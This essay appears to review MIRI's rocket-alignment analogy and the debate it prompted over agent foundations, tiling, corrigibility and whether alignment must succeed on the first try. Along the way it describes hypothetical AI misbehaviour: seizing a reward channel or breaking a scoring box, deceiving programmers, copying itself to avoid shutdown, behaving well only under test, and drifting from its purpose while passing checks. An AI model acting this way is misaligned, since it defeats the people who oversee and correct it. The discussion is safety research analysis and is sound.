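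They also wanted tools that would help with aligned systems in particular, rather than with intelligent systems in general. Soares complicates this aim in a footnote to his essay, where he grants that a theory of logical uncertainty might make AI more capable as well as easier to align, just as calculus helps both with reaching space and with steering once there. MIRI took this possibility seriously. In its 2018 strategy update, board member Anna Salamon recalls that the institute tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

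### How good the match is

A reader who reviewed the dialogue at length in January 2020 spent about five minutes looking for what the cannonball revealed about tiling agents, and decided that the link was a pun. The reviewer argued that a stable orbit is only one of many paths you could study to understand how things move high above the Earth, whereas in AI, people need a system that can make its successors keep its goals for its own sake.

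The reviewer slightly understates the importance of orbits, since the Apollo ships left for the Moon from one. But the difference is real, and it strengthens MIRI's case that tiling is relevant. If goals have to survive from one generation of AI to the next, then research on tiling addresses part of the final problem directly and needs less justification than the cannonball does. But the comparison with the cannonball no longer supports it. Newton's cannonball was worth studying because the same law governs the ball and the Moon, so what holds for the ball carries over, whereas nobody has shown that an agent that acts only on proofs is subject to the same laws as a neural network.

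There is some evidence that the difficulty comes partly from the toy problem's simplification. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. A year after Armstrong, Soares and Fallenstein argued the opposite, on the grounds that many obstacles of this type reappear in early systems of probabilistic logic. Both can be right, because the answer depends on how the probabilities work and how certain the agent demands to be. Still, if the difficulty that made the toy problem famous largely disappears once an agent is allowed to be 99 per cent sure, then much of it came from the simplification.

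Logical uncertainty is a better match, and the reviewer thought so too. Logical induction lets people describe reasoners who haven't finished thinking, much as calculus let people describe curved paths. But calculus was more useful straight away. Adding up ten one-hour steps was enough to calculate Apollo 11's distance ten hours later to within about 500 km of the exact answer. Logical induction gives no comparable assurance that a reasoner with modest computing power will come anywhere near the ideal.

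The reviewer's other main objection is that a theory of motion gives a navigator nearly everything they need, whereas a theory of agents covers only how an AI reasons. Once you can predict a rocket's path, you know which controls to change and by how much. An AI's behaviour also depends on its goals and on the state of a world that it may perceive far better than people can. A theory of agents could be complete and still leave the destination undefined, and the reviewer could not see what would correspond to the rocket's controls.

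MIRI never claimed that the theory would be enough. Soares and Fallenstein treat specifying good goals as a separate problem, along with designing systems that tolerate their makers' mistakes. But the reviewer's point applies even to the diamond-making computer, which is supposed to leave out the question of human values. Its makers would still have to tell it what diamond is. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people might define diamond by its atoms, while the machine's model of the world might describe everything in terms of quantum physics and contain nothing labelled "atom". They call the problem of finding the goal inside the machine's own model ontology identification. The rocket story is less like AI in this respect, because Beth and her colleagues can all see the Moon and agree on which object they mean.

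### What became of the two problems

In MIRI's November 2018 strategy update, Soares writes that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original tiling problem while working on something else. In a footnote, he promises a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", and explains that he was spending little time on writing papers. When Demski and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025, they cited no such paper and still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason by logic. Soares's solution does not count for much if nobody else can check it. In the same update, he calls logical induction an interesting hint about how probabilities in mathematics work rather than a full answer.

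Demski and colleagues follow up Armstrong's observation. Their agents weigh probabilities and choose whatever has the highest expected value, and a property tiles if the agent would not prefer to change it. Whether a property tiles can depend on the agent's decision rule. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $10. On tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Being the sort of person who pays is worth $45 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that would refuse at that point has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so in this case it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself.

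They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only under strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not lead to further modifications. The world must not reward or punish the agent for the way it thinks. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present the results as mathematical sketches and expect that even the next version will be "woefully unrealistic".

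To drop the last of these assumptions, they need an account of agents with limited reasoning ability, which connects the two toy problems. They start with logical induction, but it doesn't fit well. The early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. An updateless agent that acted on the commitments it would have made at that stage would be acting more or less arbitrarily.

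*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated note that builds on their theorem, contains an attempt to fill the gap. Its agent can misjudge the value of its options, but if it learns well enough and some further conditions hold, the apparent advantage of rewriting itself shrinks to zero on average over time. Occasional mistakes can continue even as the average goes to zero, however, and one might be enough for an agent to change itself permanently. Demski and colleagues had already noticed that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was wise, because it never sees all the consequences.

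Other researchers have worked around the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that no system can fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. One commenter on the tiling research suggested that developers could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping an AI's basic learning algorithm fixed while what it learned grew more powerful. The AI would then never have to approve a new version of that algorithm, provided the algorithm really did stay fixed.

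Logical induction has had a wider influence on later work. *Math for AI safety* recommends it as a way for programs like DupocBot to be partly confident that an opponent will cooperate when they have not yet found a proof either way. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective for language models based on the related idea of a bookmaker with limited computing power.

The result closest to current practice comes from outside MIRI. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that propose changes to their own code or prompts, with an automatic check that accepts or rejects each change. They prove that no check that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The proof builds a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. As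 with Löb's theorem, caution is still possible, since a check that rejected every change would never accept a bad one.

The guarantees hold again if the check only has to measure performance on tests of limited length and the number of proposals is limited. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which every step raises the test score while lowering the true one, so an agent could pass its check at every generation while moving further from its purpose.

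## How much understanding is needed before building

A self-improving agent that passes every check while drifting from its purpose raises the question of how well people must understand a design before they build it. Beth and Alfonso argue over this at the end of the dialogue. Beth sets the bar very high, giving a design that merely seems plausible roughly a 0 per cent chance of success, and one that seems certain to work in good conditions about 85 per cent.

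### Designs that someone can prove wrong

Those figures concern the chances of a single design, but Beth demands more than plausibility because of how vague designs affect the whole field. Nobody can show that the inventor of a vague design is wrong, so nobody learns from the argument, and the next inventor starts from the same place. Beth therefore asks for a sketch of how a simplified rocket would move, definite enough that its author can't later say, "Oh, I didn't mean that".

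AI has at least one clear example of such a sketch, Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It is a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations and acts to maximize its reward. Yudkowsky, in *Unbounded analysis*, calls it a watershed for alignment theory. Because Hutter had specified the agent completely, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its reward channel, and nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else.

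Soares works through another example in the Google talk that MIRI published. He wants Mickey's broom to fill the cauldron until someone presses a button, and then to suspend itself. The broom should have no reason to press the button or to block it, but it should want to keep the button working. Soares tries giving the broom its normal score when the button is off, and a score for being suspended, plus a correction θ, when it is on:

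θ = max E[U_normal] − max E[U_suspend]

Here E means the expected value, and each maximum is taken over the broom's possible actions. If the broom expects 0.9 from carrying on and 1 from being suspended, θ is −0.1. Both outcomes are then worth 0.9, so the broom doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, or whether the button works. Soares shows that the formula makes the broom act as if nobody will ever press the button, so it would approve an update that deleted the button as dead code. The idea sounds reasonable in words, and the flaw became clear only when it was written as an equation.

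This argument for precision holds even if the 0 per cent figure is wrong, but it doesn't show that precision has to come from mathematics. Claims about a trained system can also be refuted, because people can run the system and see what it does. Nobody can run AIXI, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that errors are more likely to go unnoticed in work on programs that can't be run.

### Solving it with an unlimited computer

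In an essay that MIRI (2015) published five months before the rocket essay, Soares explains how the institute chose its problems. Its researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had unlimited computing power. Someone who can't say what program they would run on an unlimited computer is confused about the problem itself, so faster hardware won't help.

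Chess failed this test in Poe's day but passes it now. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes how an ideal player would choose a move. Every game must end under the rules, so a machine can work backwards from the endings to find out who can force a win. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each player gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million of these games every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

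Shannon then simplifies the ideal into a program a computer could run. The program looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula, in which a queen counts 9 and a rook 5. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Even with this outline, 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Yudkowsky notes that programmers needed several new basic ideas along the way.

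Soares argues that someone who knew only what Poe knew would probably not have been ready to write a practical chess program. Shannon's account of a machine that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 complicates this a little. The machine could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king by following explicit rules for that ending, without searching a tree of moves. So someone could build a machine for a small part of the game without a method for the whole, although the rules for that part would not have helped much with the rest.

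Soares's AI version of the test is a diamond-making computer, which in the 2015 essay is the size of Jupiter. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Researchers do know how to solve a large class of AI problems by brute force. For example, suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program could treat every program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard guesses that conflict with its observations, give more weight to simpler ones, and choose the answers that should score best according to the remaining guesses.

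This method fails for diamond. If the machine can break open the box, the best-scoring plan is probably to do that and make the box give the top score forever. Real diamond doesn't come with a score, so the machine would have to look inside each guess and count the diamond in the future that guess predicts. But the guesses are opaque programs that predict only what the machine will observe, so the machine runs into the problem of ontology identification.

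In the Google talk, Soares adds the more modest task of putting a strawberry on a plate "without producing any catastrophic side-effects". He says he couldn't write a program for either task, no matter how large the computer, but he could use something like AIXI to write one that changed the future powerfully, though not in a direction he chose. He takes this as a sign that people are more confused about alignment than about making AI powerful.

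The test can mislead, because unlimited computing power makes some problems harder. A program that considers every possible plan will find the one that breaks the box, while a weaker system might never find it. People also put strawberries on plates safely, though nobody can write down the program they follow. So failing the test is good evidence that researchers don't understand ideal agents, but weaker evidence that they can't get a limited system to do the task.

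Yudkowsky also warns against simplifying away the difficult part of a problem. For example, someone could "solve" the tiling problem by assuming that an agent can simulate its successor exactly, when the whole difficulty is that it can't. He says one warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write.

### The case without the rocket

One reader who was just learning about MIRI's research said that the dialogue made them less convinced of the research's value. They expected AI researchers to be much more competent than the story's spaceplane engineers, and they didn't see why an analogy should be strong evidence that MIRI was right. They found an essay by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, far clearer and more persuasive. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the essay as an account of the key motivations for "highly reliable agent design", the institute's name for research on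 problems such as logical uncertainty and decision theory.

Taylor distinguishes reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that they don't. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, understand its method of searching through moves and the way they trained it. They don't understand whatever its neural network does to judge a move. Taylor calls the part they understand top-level reasoning and the rest subsystem reasoning. Her argument has five steps:

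1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the world's course will be good at planning, which means predicting the consequences of their actions and choosing accordingly.
2. If AI development continues as it is, this planning won't take place at the top level.
3. So it will take place in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Planning that arises this way will come with a more or less random goal, which won't match human interests.
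5. So the first such systems will have the wrong goals, and the result will be a catastrophe.

A critic can say which step they reject, which is hard to do with the rocket story. One person whose questions prompted the essay was most sceptical of step 1. He expected the first powerful systems to plan well only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does. He was also undecided about step 4, because selection during training might push a system towards a reasonable goal.

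The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than Beth's. Taylor lists four ways to avoid the catastrophe. People could do the planning themselves and use AI only as a tool. They could hope that the top level stays in control without special effort. They could learn to align planners they don't understand, which was the main aim of Paul Christiano's research. Or they could discover a simple core of good reasoning and build AI around it, which was MIRI's plan. Taylor admits that nobody had made a clean argument for looking for this core in topics like decision theory, and that the choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to put into words.

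In the discussion below the essay, Soares clarifies that he expects people could build a very capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and that such an AI would be much harder to align. He says he would be less worried if building one required that understanding.

### Dewey's assessment

Later in 2017 Daniel Dewey published his own assessment of the research. He led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, and had fallen back on the simple argument that without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic in a sufficiently powerful system.

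Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's research would produce the understanding MIRI wanted. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Few AI researchers, including the professors Open Philanthropy had asked to review five of MIRI's papers, were enthusiastic about the work.

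He gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10 per cent after considering the alternatives. He preferred to train systems to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve. He quoted Christiano's argument that the right behaviour lies in a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours, such as asking the user what to do, and that a system landing anywhere in the crater will move towards the centre. If Christiano is right, an approximate understanding of human wishes is very useful, and Beth's 0 per cent is badly wrong.

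Even so, Dewey wanted some of the research to continue because few others would do or fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. He warned that some of his estimates were probably wrong. A 10 per cent chance of significantly helping to avoid a catastrophe is a good reason to fund a small group, but it falls far short of showing that success depends on the group's results.

In reply, Soares compared the mistakes he feared to an early 1970s decision about the C programming language. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result. The comparison shows how much harm a small early choice can cause. It also supports Dewey's position, since people have run much of the world's software on C for decades and patched the holes as they found them.

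Soares also said that AI code didn't need to be free of bugs or proved safe. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was that the system wouldn't work. Another likely result was that the developers would see that the system was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

### Machines that work before anyone knows why

Engineers have often built working machines before anyone had a theory of them, and rockets are a partial example. In the 2015 essay, Soares accepts that researchers were improving neural networks by trial and error, without a theory of why they worked, and that this had produced many useful applications. But he claims that people need theory to trust a system smarter than they are.

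He supports it with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One solution didn't use the capacitors that human designers rely on, and instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. If the researchers had tested only on a simulated board, they would have missed this unless they had thought to simulate radio waves. The example shows that a search can exploit things its designers left out of their tests. But Bird and Layzell learned about the radio by building the circuit and examining it, without a theory that predicted it.

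Soares also gives examples of theory preceding engineering, such as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church working out what machines can compute before modern computers existed. A critic on LessWrong replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer nearly a century earlier, and that companies had sold special-purpose ones for decades. Soares's list contains only successes, so we can't use it to estimate how often attempts to develop a theory in advance fail.

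Beth doesn't explain how she gets 0 per cent. A simple model can produce both of her figures if a Moon flight needs ten independent things to go right. The flight has an 85 per cent chance of success if the designers are 98.4 per cent sure of each, and about a one in a thousand chance if each is a coin toss. But if the pilot can correct nine failures out of ten, each coin toss becomes a 95 per cent chance, and the vague design reaches the Moon about 60 per cent of the time. So the model gives Beth's answer only if a single failure usually ruins the flight, and the dialogue supports that assumption only with her claim about the steering fins.

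### Too early, and then too late

A LessWrong reader of Soares's rocket essay objected that MIRI was working much too early, comparing its research to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make the Saturn V safe using what they knew about fire arrows. The reply was that MIRI's work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would have been hard, but much easier than safety engineering for a rocket nobody could yet imagine.

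The reply fairly describes the kind of work MIRI did, but it assumes that the mathematicians would have known to study calculus and gravity. In the essay MIRI published, Soares admits that this is easy to say only in hindsight. Early theorists might as easily have chosen the aether or Aristotle's physics, and might not have been able to tell which programme was fruitless. Soares answers the worry about timing by saying that people have often laid theoretical foundations decades ahead. Yet one of his own examples, probability theory, went through hundreds of years of paradoxes before Andrey Kolmogorov gave it a firm foundation.

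*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI had moved away from agent foundations because it had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should work on enhancing human intelligence instead. This is consistent with Beth's standard, because someone who thinks half-understood designs have no chance of working, and doesn't expect full understanding in time, has little reason to build at all.

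### Newton or general relativity

Soares asks in the rocket essay whether Newton's theory of gravity is enough for a Moon landing, or whether engineers need Einstein's general relativity. He doesn't answer directly, but he says that nobody should halt a space programme to wait for a unified theory of physics. Newton's theory is accurate enough for the trip. On a transfer orbit, the corrections from relativity would shift the far end of the path by well under a kilometre, while an error of 0.1 feet per second in the departure burn, the tolerance in Wheeler's example, would shift it by more than 100 km. The pilot has to correct for the engine's error anyway.

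How good a theory of agents must be depends on what people want to do with it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments for MIRI's research that people often conflate. The most modest is that the research has incidental benefits, such as revealing ways that AI systems could fail. The deconfusion argument, for which they cite the rocket dialogue, is that nobody can align advanced AI without becoming much less confused about agents, though an imprecise theory may be enough. In the third argument, the theory must be exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up. In the most demanding, it must predict roughly what any AI system will do, even one whose workings nobody understands.

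Beth moves between these kinds of understanding. She defends studying the cannonball as a way to become less confused, but the 85 per cent she would give a well-understood design requires something much closer to a theory of how to build one. Someone who trains a neural network, rather than building a system from a theory, would need a theory that can predict any system if they wanted to rely on theory alone to show that theirs was safe.

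Astronomers could tell that Newton's theory was good enough for a flight to the Moon long before anyone flew there, because it predicted where the Moon and planets would be. Dewey looked for a similar record when he asked whether MIRI's kind of theory had ever predicted or explained a fault in an existing AI system.

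## Course correction and the cost of a first failure

Beth's estimate of roughly 0 per cent makes sense only if a pilot can't repair most mistakes in flight, and Alfonso thinks a pilot can. His plan relies on course correction, fixing errors during operation instead of preventing them beforehand. Most engineering relies on it, and Beth agrees that a real rocket would need it.

Beth's only answer in MIRI's dialogue is the unexplained warning that fins may stop working high up. She is right about real rockets, because a fin steers by pushing against air, and there is almost none above 100 km. A spacecraft steers by throwing out some of its own mass, so every correction uses up fuel that it can't replace. The exhaust from the Apollo spacecraft's main engine left at about 3.1 km/s. At that exhaust speed, if the 3.1 km/s burn towards the Moon falls 1 per cent short, making up the difference straight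 away uses fuel equal to about 1 per cent of the ship's mass. Cancelling the whole burn to go back and start again uses nearly two-thirds of the ship's mass. Beth is also right to suspect that conditions get calmer higher up, so a pilot in space has fewer disturbances to correct.

Even with better fins, Alfonso's pilot would need to know the right course to steer back onto it. A pilot who kept turning towards the Moon and firing the engine would ruin a good trajectory. Similarly, developers can train bad behaviour out of an AI system only if they recognise it as bad, which is hard when the system's work is too complicated to check or when the system hides what it is doing.

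### What a missed Moon costs

Neither speaker claims that missing the Moon would be a disaster. Rockets in their world usually explode, and people keep building them. Beth calls aiming the most urgent safety problem only because it will probably take the longest to solve.

Readers on LessWrong thought this was the dialogue's main gap, and one of them wrote the missing exchange. In it, Alfonso points out that early aeroplanes often crashed, and that theory and experiment improved together. Beth replies that the first rocket to fly very high and miss the Moon will be powerful enough to destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. When Alfonso asks why, she says a rocket has to keep gaining power as it climbs, and he tells her the analogy is getting a bit strained.

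Defenders replied that an analogy only has to match in the ways it is being used. Yudkowsky was using this one to describe the understanding he thought the field lacked, and people had argued elsewhere that the first powerful AI has to be right. One defender mentioned the physicist Max Tegmark's story that successive technologies leave less room for error. People could survive a few mistakes with fire, mistakes with nuclear weapons would do far more damage, and a first mistake with some later technology might kill everyone.

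This is a fair defence of the dialogue as a description of a kind of research. But it gives little support to Beth's strict standard, because a low chance of success matters less when people can fail and try again. If a design has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a thousand independent launches have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, even if nobody learns from the failures. Engineers do learn, so their chances would be better. Her standard is reasonable only if people get very few launches.

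Another reader took hope from Apollo, because the first crewed attempt to land on the Moon succeeded after many uncrewed probes had failed. Someone replied that a Saturn V was easier to model because its parts kept the same functions throughout the flight, whereas a self-improving AI would be more like a rocket that used its own exhaust to melt down and recast its parts on the way.

### Stress, patches and loopholes

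Soares had already made the missing argument in his 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published. He gave three reasons to expect alignment to be hard and illustrated each with a comparison.

Rockets explode at a far higher rate than aeroplanes crash, because a rocket passes through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, does so faster, and carries more explosive material. Soares similarly expects a general AI system to face a wider range of stresses than a narrow one. For example, it may come to understand that people's actions affect its goals, and that it can influence those actions by changing what people believe. A slightly wrong goal is then more dangerous, because the system could pursue it by deceiving people.

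Soares contrasts a space probe with a phone app, which a company can release with bugs and fix later. According to him, NASA has given the same specification to three independent teams and let the three resulting programs vote on each decision, since all three are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. NASA does this because engineers can repair a distant probe only by radio. If the antenna, the receiver or the code that installs updates fails, they can't repair the probe.

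This is the origin of the first-try condition, the claim that some part of a system must work on its first real use because a failure there cannot be undone. Soares applies it to the parts that allow later corrections. In principle, the rest of the system could have many mistakes, as long as people could still fix them.

Unlike a probe, an AI system might also have a reason to prevent its own repair. Soares argues that a system that understands that being shut down would lower its score has an incentive to avoid this, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or convincing its programmers that it is safe. The broom has a milder version of the problem, since it would let an update delete its suspend button.

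The last comparison is with computer security. A program might have a dozen flaws, none serious in ordinary use, that an intelligent attacker could find and chain together. Soares uses the comparison to argue that any system searching a huge range of options for the best score will tend to find extreme cases that its designers never pictured. He is not proposing that developers try to outwit a hostile AI, which he calls a losing game.

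Quintin Pope, who considers training an AI more like raising a child than building a rocket, also rejects the comparison with computer security. He argues that most fields don't need the habits of computer security, and that a model in training doesn't face an adversary as a bank's software does. Users may attack the model later, but the model itself isn't trying to help them. This is a good point about present training methods, in which the developers control almost everything the model sees. But Soares worries about the search for high scores, which can find loopholes in the training itself even if no one is hostile.

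### Twice as high on half the fuel

Yudkowsky used rockets to make a different point in a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast. He said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that his mistake was unlikely to make alignment easier. He compared this to building a first rocket. The builders will be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket go "twice as high, on half the fuel" and be easier to steer than they had feared.

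Pope objected that if Yudkowsky is wrong about how hard alignment is, we should expect it to be easier than he thinks. Yudkowsky already considers the problem close to hopeless, so it could hardly be much harder than he thinks.

The two men are talking about different mistakes. An engineer's miscalculation usually makes the rocket worse, because a working design depends on many things being right at once, whereas a forecaster can either overestimate or underestimate how hard rocketry is. One critic of the analogy gave the example of someone who foresees that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship, but not that somebody will invent heat-resistant tiles.

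A defender answered that Yudkowsky meant only that builders seldom solve a problem by accident. Thomas Edison would have been very lucky to pick tungsten for his light bulb filament without thinking hard about it, and in fact the switch to tungsten took decades. The critic replied that this reading no longer fitted the interview, in which Yudkowsky was forecasting. The defender partly agreed. He thought the real dispute was about whose experience counts, that of people who make AI systems capable or that of people who try to make them do what you want.

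Another defender pointed out that the two sides' mistakes still have unequal effects. If a critic is wrong about one fault in a spacecraft, the craft may crash because of another, but the designers' mistakes rarely make the landing smoother than planned. This is a good reason for designers to take warnings seriously even when the details are doubtful, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's overall estimate is too low rather than too high.

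Pope also thinks Yudkowsky's record in machine learning suggests he overestimates difficulty. Neither Yudkowsky nor many veterans of the field expected neural networks to work as well as they do. Yudkowsky also doubted that generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce fakes and another to detect them, had worked right away, but they had. These cases show that AI has sometimes gone higher on less fuel than people expected. They are weaker evidence about steering, because they concern how capable the systems became. Pope thinks the difficulty of making AI capable and the difficulty of steering it go together. One of his supporters said AI's equivalent of the heat-resistant tile is a method that builds human preferences into a model from the start of its training.

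### The Starship launch

In April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time, and it blew up before reaching orbit. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose first prototype fails to reach orbit and land safely may be great at running a rocket company, but isn't qualified to run one building artificial general intelligence. He added that no other human is qualified either.

*The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2023) describes the poor reception of Yudkowsky's comparison between Starship's first launch and building a superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, who likes the rocket analogy, replied that Elon Musk's plans had never depended on success at the first attempt, because rocket makers can fail and learn. Paul Graham, the investor, said that the trade-off between risk and reward was totally different. Yudkowsky admitted that he had written it badly and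 agreed that SpaceX should not have tried to make the first launch perfect. He meant that a species that could hurriedly build a superintelligence and have it work first time would also succeed first time at much easier things, such as Starship.

Mowshowitz breaks the argument down into four claims:

1. At some point there will be a first AI system capable of wiping people out.
2. Aligning it will differ in important ways from aligning earlier systems.
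3. Whatever people do to align it will either work or not.
4. If it doesn't work, it will be too late to try again.

If any of these is false, he says, the problem becomes much easier. He considers the third fairly secure, and thinks the most hopeful way out might be other, aligned systems strong enough to contain the first one that goes wrong. He also thinks that tests on weak systems can show that a technique fails, but not that it will work on strong ones.

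The exploding Starship is not evidence for or against any of the four claims. It would be evidence about what people can do at a first attempt only if SpaceX had been trying hard to succeed at it, and Mowshowitz himself reports that the company launched without the proper launch pad because nobody wanted to wait for it.

A reader of his essay suggested that a better measure is how much more it would cost to get a rocket right first time. An extra 10 per cent would be manageable, doubling the cost would be a problem but nowhere near doom, and a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem. Starship's failure shows only that avoiding it would have cost something, perhaps 1 per cent or 10 per cent more. In this reader's view, the whole argument conflates having no second chance with having no chance to experiment. A company that had to succeed at its first launch could still test engines,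 fly smaller rockets and run simulations.

Someone else answered that reliability gets expensive quickly, and that cutting the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent might take ten times the money and time. Neither had data. Nobody on either side knew how the cost of a first success in AI would compare with that in rocketry, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on the cost being far higher in AI.

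### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares made the first-try condition central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose tenth chapter discusses space probes. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the clearest version of the argument. "Before" is the period when no AI system could kill everyone or resist being changed, and "After" is the period when one could. Developers can safely run tests only Before, but their methods have to work After.

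More testing can't remove the gap between an AI that can't take over and one that can, because an AI that can't take over knows this if it reasons correctly. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. The townspeople can watch him and beat him up if he abuses his position, so his good behavior tells you little about what he would do with an army. Developers could trick an AI into believing it could seize power, but then they would be testing a system weak enough to be fooled. Reading its internal states would help, though only if their theory of how minds work also held for a much smarter mind, and they could not check that beforehand.

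The supplement also returns to Newton's theory, which is accurate enough for a flight to the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who promise the Earth great wealth if it delivers a package to another star and destruction if it fails. Newton's theory would have an enormous record of success but would be wrong at the speeds the delivery needed. Before the attempt, the only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that the theory does not predict.

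The Newton example shows that a theory can pass thousands of tests and still fail outside their range. It also shows that measurements inside that range can reveal the failure in advance, if people take the anomalies seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator would insist on an explanation of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so their worry is about institutions as much as knowledge.

Yudkowsky (2026) gives two real cases in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had foreseen the need for repairs and built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna,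 so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a fix. Soares had described this same failure in 2017, in which an attempted correction destroys the means of making further corrections.

The other case is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the long flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes, and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

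Yudkowsky grants that losing the Mars Observer was final only for the people who had staked part of their careers on it, since humanity could build another probe. He claims that a superintelligence would be as inaccessible as a probe, but that nobody would survive a failure. He also rejects the idea that many small attempts add up to many attempts at the whole. A shoe company can try many shoe designs, but its founders usually get one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out.

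### Anything or enough

Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between two claims. One is that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try. The other, as a reader quoted it beneath Yudkowsky's essay, is that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" before that try. Christiano expects to learn a lot from trial and error.

Yudkowsky denies holding the second claim, or ever having wanted to get everything right from pure theory. One of his defenders said the disagreement is about whether people learn enough, not whether they learn anything. Sam Marks, another critic, accepted that there will be critical tries, but he thinks work on weaker systems can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe at each one. He also thinks Yudkowsky rarely addresses the best reasons for expecting this.

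If both sides accept this, the probes can't settle the dispute. They show that lessons from earlier missions may not be enough, which no one denies, but not how much people will learn from weaker AI. That depends on how similar the weaker systems are to the dangerous ones and how long people have to study them.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a critique of the book, Joe Carlsmith argues that the required standard is lower than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. He agrees with them that AI systems trained by current methods may well end up with strange motives, and that a system that pushed the whole future towards slightly wrong values could make it worthless. But he thinks developers should instead build a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

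Carlsmith illustrates the difference with pictures of cats. A program can classify cat photographs reliably even if it doesn't see cats quite as people do and someone can construct odd images that fool it. If you asked for the most cat-like image possible, a small error in its idea of a cat would matter much more, because the search would favor images that the program wrongly rates as cat-like. Refusing dangerous actions, he argues, is more like classifying. An AI that cares about "schmonesty", his name for something slightly different from honesty, may still refuse to tell the lies that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy.

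He admits this may fail. An AI with a long-term goal might obey every prohibition literally and find another route to power, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. It might also behave well only while people were testing it. He also thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives would be extremely dangerous, even if it might work.

Carlsmith also questions how large the jump from Before to After has to be. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to picture an AI that grows much smarter and gains dangerous options at the same time. Developers could instead raise its intelligence only while it has no way to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at that level before trusting it with anything important. A commenter on the same dispute made a similar proposal in rocketry terms. Developers could pause training below human level and make course corrections, specifying what the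 system should want using concepts it had already learned. The commenter still expected the first real deployment to be unique.

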